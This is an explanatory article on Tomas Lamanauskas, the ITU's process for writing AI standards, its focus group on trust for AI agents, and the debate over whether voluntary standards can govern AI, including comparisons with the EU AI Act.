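# Tomas Lamanauskas on AI technical standards and the ITU's standardization work

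## Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU and its AI standards

Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania is Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Founded in 1865, the ITU coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and is one of the bodies through which governments and companies agree on technical standards for communications networks. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups. In speeches and articles, Lamanauskas has argued that technical standards can help govern artificial intelligence because they adapt faster than law.

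### The post and its holder

Member states elected Lamanauskas on 29 September 2022 in Bucharest, at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to set the agency's direction and elect its leaders. He won in a single round with 105 votes, against 59 for Chaesub Lee of the Republic of Korea and 12 for Gisa Fuatai Purcell of Samoa, according to the official result from the ITU (2022). He had previously headed the ITU's Corporate Strategy Division and was working in the private sector when he ran. In its announcement that day, the ITU (2022) listed his pledges of broad partnerships for connectivity, more ambition on net-zero emissions, and results-based management inside the agency, none of which concerned AI. His four-year term began on 1 January 2023.

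The deputy assists the Secretary-General, takes on the tasks she assigns and stands in for her when she is away, according to the Bahamas Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Aide Memoire*, a paper supporting a later candidate. The deputy does not run the standards work. The ITU has five elected officials, and member states choose the directors of its three bureaus in separate secret ballots, according to the ITU. Seizo Onoe of Japan directs the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, which supports the ITU's standardization sector (ITU-T). On 13 November 2026 Onoe, the only candidate, won a second term that runs to the end of 2030, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026). When Lamanauskas speaks about the ITU's AI standards, he is promoting work that Onoe's bureau supports and that the members' own experts write.

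His successor will be Adel Darwish of Bahrain, who has led the ITU's regional office for the Arab States since 2020. Member states elected Darwish at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha on 13 November 2026, with 90 of 177 votes in the final round, according to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026). The other two candidates were Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas, who lost in the final round, and Carlos Baigorri, head of Brazil's telecoms regulator, who was eliminated one round earlier. Lamanauskas was not a candidate, and he was not on an earlier candidate list on the ITU's *Elections* page, which named Bosun Tijani of Nigeria, Baigorri and Bereaux.

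### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how a product, system or process should work, or how to test or manage it. For example, the ITU's X.509 standard defines the digital certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is the one it claims to be. Because both sides follow the same specification, their software works together even if the browser's maker and the site's owner have never dealt with each other. Engineers call this property interoperability.

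Standards are easy to confuse with laws, statements of principles and company policies, which people also call rules for AI. A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it, whereas a law binds everyone in its territory and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A statement of principles may declare that AI agents should be accountable, but a standard is meant to specify details such as which records an agent must keep and in what format. A company policy can be just as detailed, but one firm writes it for its own products and can change it whenever it likes. Changing a standard requires the agreement of a body that includes the firm's competitors and, in the ITU's case, governments.

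### From proposal to Recommendation

The ITU-T calls its finished standards Recommendations. Its experts work in study groups, such as Study Group 13 on future networks, Study Group 17 on security and Study Group 21 on multimedia. Each group divides its field into "Questions", which are in effect standing teams with a defined topic.

A text begins as a written proposal from a member. The study group decides whether to accept it as a work item, and it accepts most proposals. At its meeting in Geneva from 1 to 10 June 2026, Study Group 17 accepted 71 of 78, according to the ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026). Fifty-two of those were for Recommendations, and most of the others were for technical reports, which set no requirements. After a proposal is accepted, experts from the members draft and revise the text over a series of meetings until the group considers it mature.

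The ITU's rules provide two routes for approving a draft. Under the alternative approval process, which suits purely technical texts, the study group "consents" to a draft and opens a last call for comments. If no substantive comments arrive, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. The traditional approval process is for texts that may have regulatory or policy consequences. The group "determines" the draft, the bureau consults all the member states, and the group decides at a later meeting, where governments have the final say. Study Group 17's team for AI security uses the traditional route by default, so states decide whether a draft AI security standard is approved, even if a company's engineers wrote most of it.

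The draft Recommendation X.2211, "Security requirements for AI systems", shows the sequence. Study Group 17 determined it in June 2026. The bureau's notice consulting member states is dated 4 June in the ITU's *Circulars*, and the group's next plenary runs from 20 to 29 January 2027. The multimedia group is no faster at this stage. Drafts it sent to member states on 30 September 2026 are due for approval in the second half of April 2027. The last step alone therefore takes more than six months after drafting ends, which is evidence against the claim that standards are quick.

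A draft can also fail to gain approval after consultation. The same June meeting approved ten Recommendations by the traditional route but not an eleventh, X.2210, which contains implementation guidelines for digital watermarking (hiding a software-detectable signal in a picture or recording). In July the ITU's Study Group 11 declined to approve a draft, Q.5057, after member states had replied.

When a subject is too new for drafting to start, a study group can set up a focus group, a temporary body that studies the subject and passes its findings to the groups that write standards. Unlike in ordinary study group work, people from outside the ITU's membership may contribute, and the group does not have to produce a Recommendation. It can collect use cases, settle vocabulary and find out what other bodies have already done. Its reports do not have the status of Recommendations. Earlier focus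 groups on AI looked at autonomous networks, health, agriculture, disaster risk and self-driving cars.

The ITU works alongside two other international standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for almost every industry, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes them for electrical and electronic technology. Both work through national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, whereas governments and companies join the ITU directly. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology that also writes AI standards. The three organisations coordinate through a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation, which is also responsible for a series of AI standards summits, a shared database and a forum on deepfakes. They have developed some standards jointly, including JPEG AI, an image format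 that compresses pictures with a trained neural network.

### What the ITU's AI standards cover

In *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, based on remarks of 17 March 2025, Lamanauskas gave figures of 120 published AI standards and 130 more in development. Later counts are higher. A slide presentation from the ITU (2025) in November 2025 gave more than 400 "AI standards & technical reports", published or under development, and the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), dated 30 March 2026, gives over 470 "AI standards and related publications". The later totals include reports and other publications and do not separate finished texts from drafts, so they do not show that the number of standards nearly doubled in a year. His figure of 120 is still more informative about how many AI standards a company could apply, though it is now well out of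 date.

Totals like these are a poor guide to what the standards do for AI governance, because a large share of them have little to do with it. Those standards help engineers use AI for particular tasks, such as predicting service quality, balancing traffic loads and automating maintenance in telecoms networks. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for AI-enabled automated customer service systems* describes Recommendation Q.4180, which the ITU approved on 29 April 2026 and which gives the architecture of such a system. The multimedia group alone accounts for more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. The AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* includes titles on requirements for software that detects driver behaviour and for AI that generates code in multimedia applications. Work on health is at an earlier stage. The ITU, the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual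 Property Organization run a joint initiative to promote common guidelines, which the ITU classes as pre-standardization.

Fewer standards are meant to make AI itself safer or more accountable, and most of them are newer. Besides X.2211, Study Group 17 has draft Recommendations before member states on securing generative AI services and on federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The environmental study group has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. Other documents give criteria for testing foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many applications.

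The two purposes overlap. Recommendation Q.4081 covers AI models that telecoms operators use to manage traffic and detect faults. These models learned from past data, so they can become less accurate as the network changes. The standard sets out how to monitor them for performance, reliability and long-term accuracy, according to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*. An operator would adopt it to keep the network running, but checking a deployed model for decay is also a safety practice that would make sense well beyond telecoms.

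The balance reflects the ITU's mandate. The ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* directed the agency to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to focus on networks that can support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. The resolution acknowledges that AI brings challenges as well as opportunities, but it does not instruct the ITU to make AI safe.

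A safety standard can set a common way to assess AI models. Recommendation F.748.77, which the ITU approved on 14 December 2025 and published on 11 March 2026, is a general framework for assessing foundation models. Its criteria and procedures cover performance, reliability and security, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. Such a framework makes results comparable. If two suppliers each offer a ministry glowing results from tests they designed themselves, the ministry can instead ask both for an assessment under the same framework, and a third party can repeat it.

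A Recommendation does not require developers to run the assessment, admit an independent assessor or publish a bad result, and it cannot keep a model that does poorly off the market. The framework would become binding only if the ministry wrote such conditions into its contract or a legislature wrote them into law. The technology it describes also keeps changing. Almost three months passed between the document's approval and its publication, and AI developers routinely release new models in that much time.

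### The focus group on AI agents

The ITU's most direct attempt to keep up with recent AI is the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which the ITU (2026) announced on 9 July 2026 at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. An AI agent here is software that interprets a goal and acts on it for a user, often by calling on other tools and agents. The ITU says it is worried that agents will impersonate people or organisations, or take unauthorised actions. Onoe (2026) describes a similar pressure in *AI for Good 2026*, written after the summit, saying that automated traffic already makes up more than half of all internet traffic and that this happened sooner than anyone expected.

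An agent booking a trip might contact an airline's system, which passes a charge to a payment service. The payment service needs to verify which agent made the request, whom it acts for, how much it may spend and whether the user has since withdrawn permission. Identity systems built for people and fixed machines handle this badly, because authority passes down a chain and can change from minute to minute. The ITU's terms of reference for the group therefore treat trust as something that systems must keep re-evaluating based on an agent's behaviour and the limits of its authority.

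The group is to produce use cases, architectures for identity and for finding other agents, frameworks for establishing and revoking trust, a machine-readable format for trust information, and criteria for assessing all of these. The annex also suggests more specific studies. One would cover agents that make payments, including industry efforts from Mastercard and Visa. Another would examine whether X.509 certificates can evolve to suit agents, and a third would determine when a human should be able to intervene and what audit trail an agent must leave.

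The ITU presents the project as a way to keep agents accountable, so some of the exclusions in the group's terms of reference are surprising. The group may not work on AI governance, the protocols that agents use, or the content of digital IDs, which the ITU regards as a national matter. The group can therefore specify a log that shows which agent transferred money, but others must decide who pays it back.

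Study Group 17 approved the focus group at its June 2026 meeting, according to the ITU's *LS update of SG17 on agentic AI* (2026), a note to the bodies that oversee internet standards. Constantin (2026), in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, observed that the ITU was starting with a focus group rather than a rulebook. The focus group's co-chairs are Debora Comparin, of the French company Thales, and Amir Banifatemi. The bureau scheduled the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris, and the second is due in Geneva in January 2027. The group's final reports will go to Study Group 17, which would then have to take any resulting standard through the approval steps described above.

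Without waiting for the results, Study Group 17 created a new Question on the security of AI and AI agents in April 2026. In June, the team working on it took on 18 new work items, including a technical report on vulnerabilities in the agent framework OpenClaw.

### What the Doha conference decided

Member states submitted six proposals to revise Resolution 214, which sets the ITU's AI mandate, for the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, described them a week beforehand in a CircleID opinion piece, *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. He considered five of them modest. These came from the African Telecommunication Union, the European group CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The sixth came from the United States, which had helped to propose the original resolution in 2022.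 It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and barred the ITU from work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, which is much of what Lamanauskas says standards are for.

The published outcome is milder and rather general. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the priorities delegates agreed include the secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and help for developing countries to build AI skills. Security is a more prominent aim than in 2022. AI is still linked to communications technology, and the summary contains neither the American prohibition nor an instruction to take up AI governance.

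CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's binding record. The ITU posted a provisional version on 27 November but restricts it to authorised users. Until the ITU releases the text publicly, outsiders cannot tell how much of the American proposal, if any, Resolution 214 includes.

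## The argument that standards can govern AI

Lamanauskas's case for AI standards has changed since he took office. He set out an early version in *Standards for trustworthy technologies and a green, inclusive future for all*, his remarks to the ITU's standardization advisory group on 30 May 2023. A recent call by G7 leaders for technical standards to keep AI "trustworthy" prompted the remarks, but most of what he said applied to any digital technology. He wanted standards bodies to consider climate, gender and human rights as well as engineering. He did not compare standards with law.

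In June 2024, Lamanauskas spoke at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance. According to the automatic transcript in EuroDIG's *Tomas Lamanauskas* (2024), he said that international laws and institutions develop slowly compared with technology, and concluded that governments should use the instruments they already have. His speech of 17 March 2025 at the AI Standards Hub Global Summit focused on standards and left out gender, a main theme in 2023. He said that legal frameworks are "slow to change", while standards serve national policy in an "agile, swift and flexible manner".

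The 2025 argument has five premises: standards adapt faster than law; they shape how AI systems work and so affect people's rights; they make reliable technology cheaper and help it spread; they can limit AI's environmental damage; and an open drafting process makes them legitimate. The first and last premises are in tension, because a standards body that consults more people usually takes longer.

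### Speed

The European Union's AI Act is the best available test of the claim about speed. For high-risk AI systems, the Act states general requirements and relies on standards to supply the technical detail. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these "harmonised standards" by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, appeared in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. This was 41 months after the request, and the other standards were still in development.

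Legislators were no slower, taking 39 months from the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021 to the final text in July 2024. They were also quicker to revise it. The Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and the Council and the Parliament adopted it on 29 May 2026, partly because the standards were not ready. Rules for high-risk systems that had been due in August 2026 will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products covered by other EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028.

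In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by agreeing to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus. Even so, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* puts several of the standards as late as April 2027 and describes interim guidance the Commission is drafting in case they slip again.

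The ITU might object that this comparison is unfair to it. Companies will rely on harmonised standards to show that they obey the law, so the drafters have more at stake and more people to satisfy. The ITU adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, in March 2025, well before Europe had its first harmonised AI standard. But it was probably easier to agree on because nobody's legal compliance depended on it. The International Chamber of Commerce goes further and defends the slowness. ICC (2025) argues that standards bodies earn public trust by taking time to collect contributions and reach consensus.

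Lamanauskas's comparison of standards with treaties is a better argument than the one about agility, but it supports a narrower conclusion. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he said at the AI for Good summit in July 2026 that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If he is right, even a standard that takes three years is quicker than waiting for a treaty. This gives governments a reason to use standards where they cannot agree on international law, but no reason to prefer them to national law.

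### How a voluntary standard gains force

In an interview with the podcast host Sanjay Puri, which Mukherjee summarised, Lamanauskas said that enforcement is mostly the job of national governments and that the ITU helps them do it. He does not suggest that the ITU can make anyone comply, so the force of a standard has to come from something other than the ITU's authority.

Standards get their strongest force from legislation. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the harmonised standard for that requirement. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that it meets the law. Only European standards referenced in the EU's Official Journal bring this presumption, so an ITU Recommendation does not bring it unless a European body adopts it. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the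 Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It points developers instead to a code of practice, which does not bring the presumption, as European Parliament Research notes.

A buyer can also make a standard binding by contract. If a hospital's tender requires a supplier to follow a particular test standard, a supplier that skips the tests is in breach, and the hospital can withhold payment or sue. Standards may also matter to lenders. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that they make a company "more bankable". Enforcing standards by contract needs no new legislation, which makes it attractive in countries that have no AI laws. Its weakness is that the contract protects the buyer but not people who never signed it, such as a patient whom the software misdiagnoses or a job applicant whom it rejects.

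Trade law adds a third kind of pressure. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Following a standard makes a government safer from trade complaints, and it may have to justify a stricter rule. In practice, the WTO's approach recognises only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international standards bodies, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). That gives an ITU text a status that an industry consortium's specification lacks. However, the agreement covers goods, so it would apply readily to an AI-equipped medical scanner but much less clearly to a chatbot that a foreign company offers online.

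### Effects on human rights

In his 2025 speech, Lamanauskas said that standards will shape the design and use of AI and so affect privacy, freedom of expression and access to information. The history of the internet supports his claim. Two of its basic protocols, TCP and HTTP, did not encrypt traffic, so anyone able to intercept a message could read or alter it. OHCHR found that this weakness contributed to the rise of mass surveillance programmes. Most web services have since moved to HTTPS, an encrypted version of HTTP that relies on the ITU's X.509 certificates. Engineers also introduced error code 451 for pages that are unavailable for legal reasons, which makes censorship easier to spot.

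AI standards may not have the same power. A device that does not support TCP cannot use most of the internet, so its maker has little choice but to support it. A company that ignores a standard on algorithmic bias, such as P7003 from the engineers' association IEEE, can still sell a working product. Standards for identifying AI agents could be more like TCP, because an agent that other systems do not recognise is not much use. For tests of bias or safety, someone outside the company has to press it to comply.

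It is also unclear whether standards bodies are equipped to protect rights. OHCHR found in 2023 that human rights often play only a minor role in their work. Most had made no clear commitment to rights and had no human rights staff assigned to standards. They rarely assessed the likely effects of a standard beforehand and did not systematically monitor its effects afterwards. Some participants maintained that standards are not political, and many feared that bringing in human rights would slow the work down. If they are right, the speed Lamanauskas promises may conflict with the respect for rights he also promises.

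The response has mostly been discussion. The Czech Republic submitted the findings to the ITU Council, which oversees the agency between conferences, but only for information. The United Nations Human Rights Council took note of them "with appreciation". The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and civil society groups, has described a workshop on how businesses could act on them. In March 2025 Lamanauskas said that the ITU, ISO and IEC were working with the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and aimed to embed a "human rights lens" in technical standards. OHCHR is now drafting a second report, on practical models for doing this, and says that effective integration is still needed.

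### Cheaper technology and its energy use

The premise about cost comes from telecommunications. In the interview with Puri, Lamanauskas said that innovation comes first and standardization then lets it spread. He recalled that two mobile phone technologies, GSM and CDMA, competed for years before the industry converged. Common standards let manufacturers sell the same equipment in many countries and let network operators change suppliers without replacing everything.

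The analogy with AI is only partial. Telephone networks could not connect across a border until both sides agreed on how to do it, whereas a school can open a foreign chatbot in a web browser without any such agreement. If the school cannot use it, the reason is more likely to be a missing internet connection, the price, or poor performance in the local language. Lamanauskas himself said in 2024 that 2.6 billion people were offline, and in 2025 he cited an estimated $1.6 trillion gap in digital infrastructure investment. Standards can lower the price of some equipment, but the rest of the gap would still need funding.

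Standards could do more for quality, because a common test saves a country with few AI specialists from devising its own. In the 2024 keynote, Lamanauskas cited an ITU survey in which 85% of countries had no regulatory framework for AI. A standard may be the only detailed rule in those countries, but they also have no AI regulator to act on a bad test result.

Lamanauskas acknowledged in 2025 that the environmental trend was in the wrong direction, with several leading technology companies emitting around 50% more greenhouse gases than five years earlier. A standard can define how to measure the electricity and water a model uses, so that buyers can compare models, but it cannot cap total consumption. If a model's energy use per query falls by half while the number of queries triples, its total energy use rises by 50%.

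A method of measurement is also of little use if companies do not publish the results. In October 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose models. The title of the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), shows that someone still has to pursue the objectives a law sets for such data. The ITU's newest effort relies on goodwill. O'Grady's *ITU and COP31 launch effort to advance climate-conscious AI* reports that the ITU has launched an Antalya AI Pledge on climate with the COP31 presidency.

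### Who writes the standards

Lamanauskas says that standards development must be transparent and reflect input from governments, industry, civil society and technical experts. The ITU promises to hear all participants and proceed by consensus. But it is difficult to become a participant. In 2023 a large company paid 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the ITU-T. Universities paid 3,975 francs, or half that if they were in a developing country, OHCHR found. Travel to long meetings adds to the cost, and participants do most of the detailed drafting in English without interpreters. Women made up 27% of participants in the ITU-T's study groups in 2022 and 2023.

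Few civil society organisations were on the study groups' membership lists. One obstacle was that a government can object to a particular group's membership. Some organisations get around this by joining a national delegation, which works only as long as they agree with the government that brought them. Attendees at standards meetings of all kinds come overwhelmingly from companies, especially large ones in a handful of high- and middle-income countries. These large companies can afford to follow hundreds of projects at once.

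In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. The newspaper noted that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. It is normal for companies to propose standards for what they sell, and a proposal is not an approved Recommendation. But a facial recognition standard also affects the people being filmed, and the campaign group Article 19 told the newspaper that hardly any experts in human rights or data protection attended the meetings.

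Chinese institutions are prominent in the ITU's AI work. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working test system, Stokel-Walker reports, and Chinese experts lead a new focus group on embodied AI. He points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs Study Group 17, holds Western executives partly responsible, saying they no longer know what the ITU is. China, by contrast, planned and organised its participation. On that view, absent companies and governments could correct part of the imbalance by taking part.

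European standard-setting has similar problems. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found that of the 143 members it counted on the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. These figures come second-hand from an unsigned article, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The group also complained to the Commission that the process had no public minutes or list of participants. The Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardization and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct.

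In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The ruling concerned the finished texts, and the European Ombudsman has described the remaining questions, including the lack of public access to the AI committee's agendas and minutes, as significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission for greater openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

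### The ITU as the forum

The case for the ITU begins with its membership, which gives a seat and a vote to small and poor countries that no AI company would consult. The WTO's approach also gives ITU standards international standing. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, told the 2026 summit that standards are the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance, where consensus has otherwise "proven elusive". But even that cooperation is getting harder. Metzger said at the same event that the world is more fragmented and consensus much more difficult to reach.

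The Internet Society, a non-profit that funds and hosts the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is a prominent critic of the ITU but supports its studies on AI. Before the Doha conference, it campaigned against a larger role for the agency in internet governance. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposes giving the ITU authority over domain names, routing and internet standards, as well as holding a new conference on the telecommunications treaty that divided governments in 2012. The paper supports ITU studies on AI provided that they stay within the agency's technical remit and do not duplicate work elsewhere. CircleID reports that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how delegates resolved the internet governance proposals.

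Part of the Internet Society's reasoning could still apply to AI. The Society prefers the IETF because anyone can take part without membership or fees, and anyone can read and use the results. The ITU's process is less open, and governments have the final say on texts with policy consequences. This is reassuring if the worry is corporate influence, but less so if it is surveillance, because some of the governments involved want to buy surveillance cameras.

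On this evidence, the ITU is a sensible place to set standards for AI in communications networks, and perhaps for identifying AI agents that act across borders. It has a weaker claim to decide how safe a leading AI model must be. Its mandate concerns telecommunications, and the United States, home to several of the leading developers, tried this year to bar it from any role in AI governance.

### A wrong diagnosis

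Lamanauskas said in 2025 that a made-up fact in a blog post is troubling enough, but a medical misdiagnosis is "quite another thing". For hospital software that looks for cancer in scans, a standard could specify which patients and scanners the test images must come from, so that the developer cannot test only on easy cases. It could define how to calculate the share of cancers the software finds and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. It could also require the developer to document the software's limits, and the hospital to record and report errors.

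A standard for reporting errors does not determine how many are acceptable. Imagine 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. At one setting, the software finds 95 of the cancers and wrongly flags 990 healthy people. At a stricter setting, it finds 85 and wrongly flags 198. The stricter setting spares 792 healthy people the worry and risk of further tests but misses ten more cancers. The developer could report both results in full compliance with the same standard. A hospital with many radiologists might choose the first setting, while a clinic with only one might be unable to follow up 990 false alarms.

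The AI Act also leaves this open, because it requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the standard gives no figure, the developer in effect chooses one. If it does give a figure, a committee drawn largely from industry has decided how many missed cancers are tolerable, and the presumption of conformity gives that decision legal weight. OHCHR warns that such delegation raises questions of democratic legitimacy. It calls for free public access to the documents and a way to hold the drafters accountable, such as review by a court, and it says that states keep their human rights obligations even when they delegate the details.

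A standard is even less able to settle liability. When the software misses a tumour, the patient might blame the developer, the hospital that bought it or the doctor who trusted it. Records kept to a common standard would help show what happened, such as whether the hospital had used the software with a scanner the developer never tested. A judge might also treat compliance with the standard as a sign of reasonable care. But national law must determine which of the three has to compensate the patient.

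## Joint work with ISO and IEC, the summits and the standards database

A hospital or regulator that wants to rely on an AI standard first has to find the right one. The ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE all publish AI standards, as do regional and national bodies, and no authority decides which body should cover which subject. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told a panel in Geneva in July 2025 that the proliferation of standards often confuses governments and industry. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), he said that some standards may overlap and others may not suit their purpose. He also called the typical cycle for developing a standard "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". His criticism is awkward for Lamanauskas, who presents speed as an advantage of standards, because Gill supports the joint work.

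### What each organisation contributes

ISO and IEC write their general AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, in which the ITU is not a partner. The three organisations discuss technical work of mutual interest in a separate coordination group.

ISO's main strength is its range. It has 170 national standards bodies as members and has published more than 25,000 standards and related documents, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Its president, Sung Hwan Cho, told the Geneva panel that SC 42 can draw on ISO's existing work in fields such as health informatics and finance. The IEC has long experience of conformity assessment (testing, inspection or certification to show whether something meets a standard). The ITU contributes expertise in networks and direct links with governments.

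SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An independent certification body can then audit it and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, subject to yearly checks. ISO and IEC do not issue these certificates.

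The certificate covers how an organisation is managed, not its products. If a company sells software that looks for cancer in scans, the auditor checks that the company has a procedure for dealing with errors and that staff follow it, but does not measure how many cancers the software finds. The ITU's F.748.77 is closer to a product test, because it deals with assessing a foundation model itself. A buyer could reasonably ask a supplier to follow both standards.

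Europe's EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover how a company manages its AI work, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A company that sells worldwide may therefore have to satisfy both standards. The British trade association techUK (2025) argues that convergence on AI standards can reduce fragmentation and lower compliance burdens. This is a good reason for joint work, but an agreement among the ITU, ISO and IEC would not by itself remove the European requirement.

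### What governments asked for

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. In paragraph 58 they call on standards bodies to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights", according to the text in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. In paragraph 59 they promise to promote trustworthy AI that protects linguistic and cultural diversity, and in paragraph 60 they encourage partnerships on AI training, access to open models and computing power, and help for small businesses. Only paragraph 58 mentions standards, and it sets no deadline or procedure for settling overlaps.

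ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) says these paragraphs proposed an "AI Standards Exchange", but none of them mentions one. The proposal is in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI released the same month. ANSI's *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024) says the advisory body wanted to bring together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and scientists. They would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate and evaluate those standards, and identify where new ones were needed. The proposal is a more demanding test of the later work than anything in the Compact.

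In March 2025 Lamanauskas said that the standards community had responded to the Compact "immediately". He pointed to the summit in New Delhi the previous October, a second summit due in Seoul, a standards day planned for Geneva and a database then under construction. The New Delhi summit took place within a month of the Compact's adoption, although its organisers had probably begun planning it earlier. The meetings and the database could help standards bodies coordinate, but they are not evidence that any two standards have become more compatible.

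### New Delhi and Geneva

The New Delhi summit ran from 14 to 18 October 2024, in parallel with the assembly that sets the ITU's standards programme for the next four years. It was a series of sessions within other events rather than a separate conference. IEEE SA, the standards arm of IEEE, listed an hour-long session on 14 October, and ITU's *Year of Impact* mentions others, including some at an AI for Good event on 18 October. This format may be why techUK called Seoul the first summit, although ITU (2024) had already given that title to New Delhi. The organisers' own announcement, reprinted in The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024), was also confusing because it launched a summit for 2025 but described that week's sessions in New Delhi as the "first iteration".

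In New Delhi the three organisations proposed to set up the database by 2025. They launched it in Geneva on 11 July 2025, during a day of standards sessions at the AI for Good summit.

The Geneva day, which the organisers called the International AI Standards Exchange, included some of the debate that the advisory body had wanted. After talks by executives from Etisalat, Amazon Web Services and Huawei, a roundtable brought together 100 leaders from governments, standards bodies and companies. ITU reports that participants wanted standards to prioritise the authenticity of information, the security of data and the reliability of AI. They also noted that technology cannot yet deliver some widely shared principles, such as explainability, which makes those principles hard to write into a standard. They cautioned that standards can supply definitions and frameworks for dealing with misinformation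 but cannot address its sources.

Lamanauskas was not on the panel that launched the database. Jamoussi moderated, and the speakers were Gill, Cho, Onoe, Metzger, Kathleen Kramer of IEEE and Paul Gaskell of the British government. Onoe had written about the database in *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world* (2024), five months before Lamanauskas mentioned it in his speech. In the announcements from Seoul, Onoe again spoke for the ITU, alongside Cho and the IEC's president, Jo Cops. Lamanauskas's public role was to promote this work and present it as a response to the Compact.

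### The Seoul Statement

The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted the Seoul summit on 2 and 3 December 2025. In a press release issued on the first morning, the organisers said they expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, and ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) repeated those figures a week later. But ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 participants from 49 countries.

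The ITU, ISO and IEC issued their joint Seoul Statement in the same press release, so the two days of discussion could not have affected its wording. They made four commitments in it but set no deadlines or targets and did not say how they would report progress.

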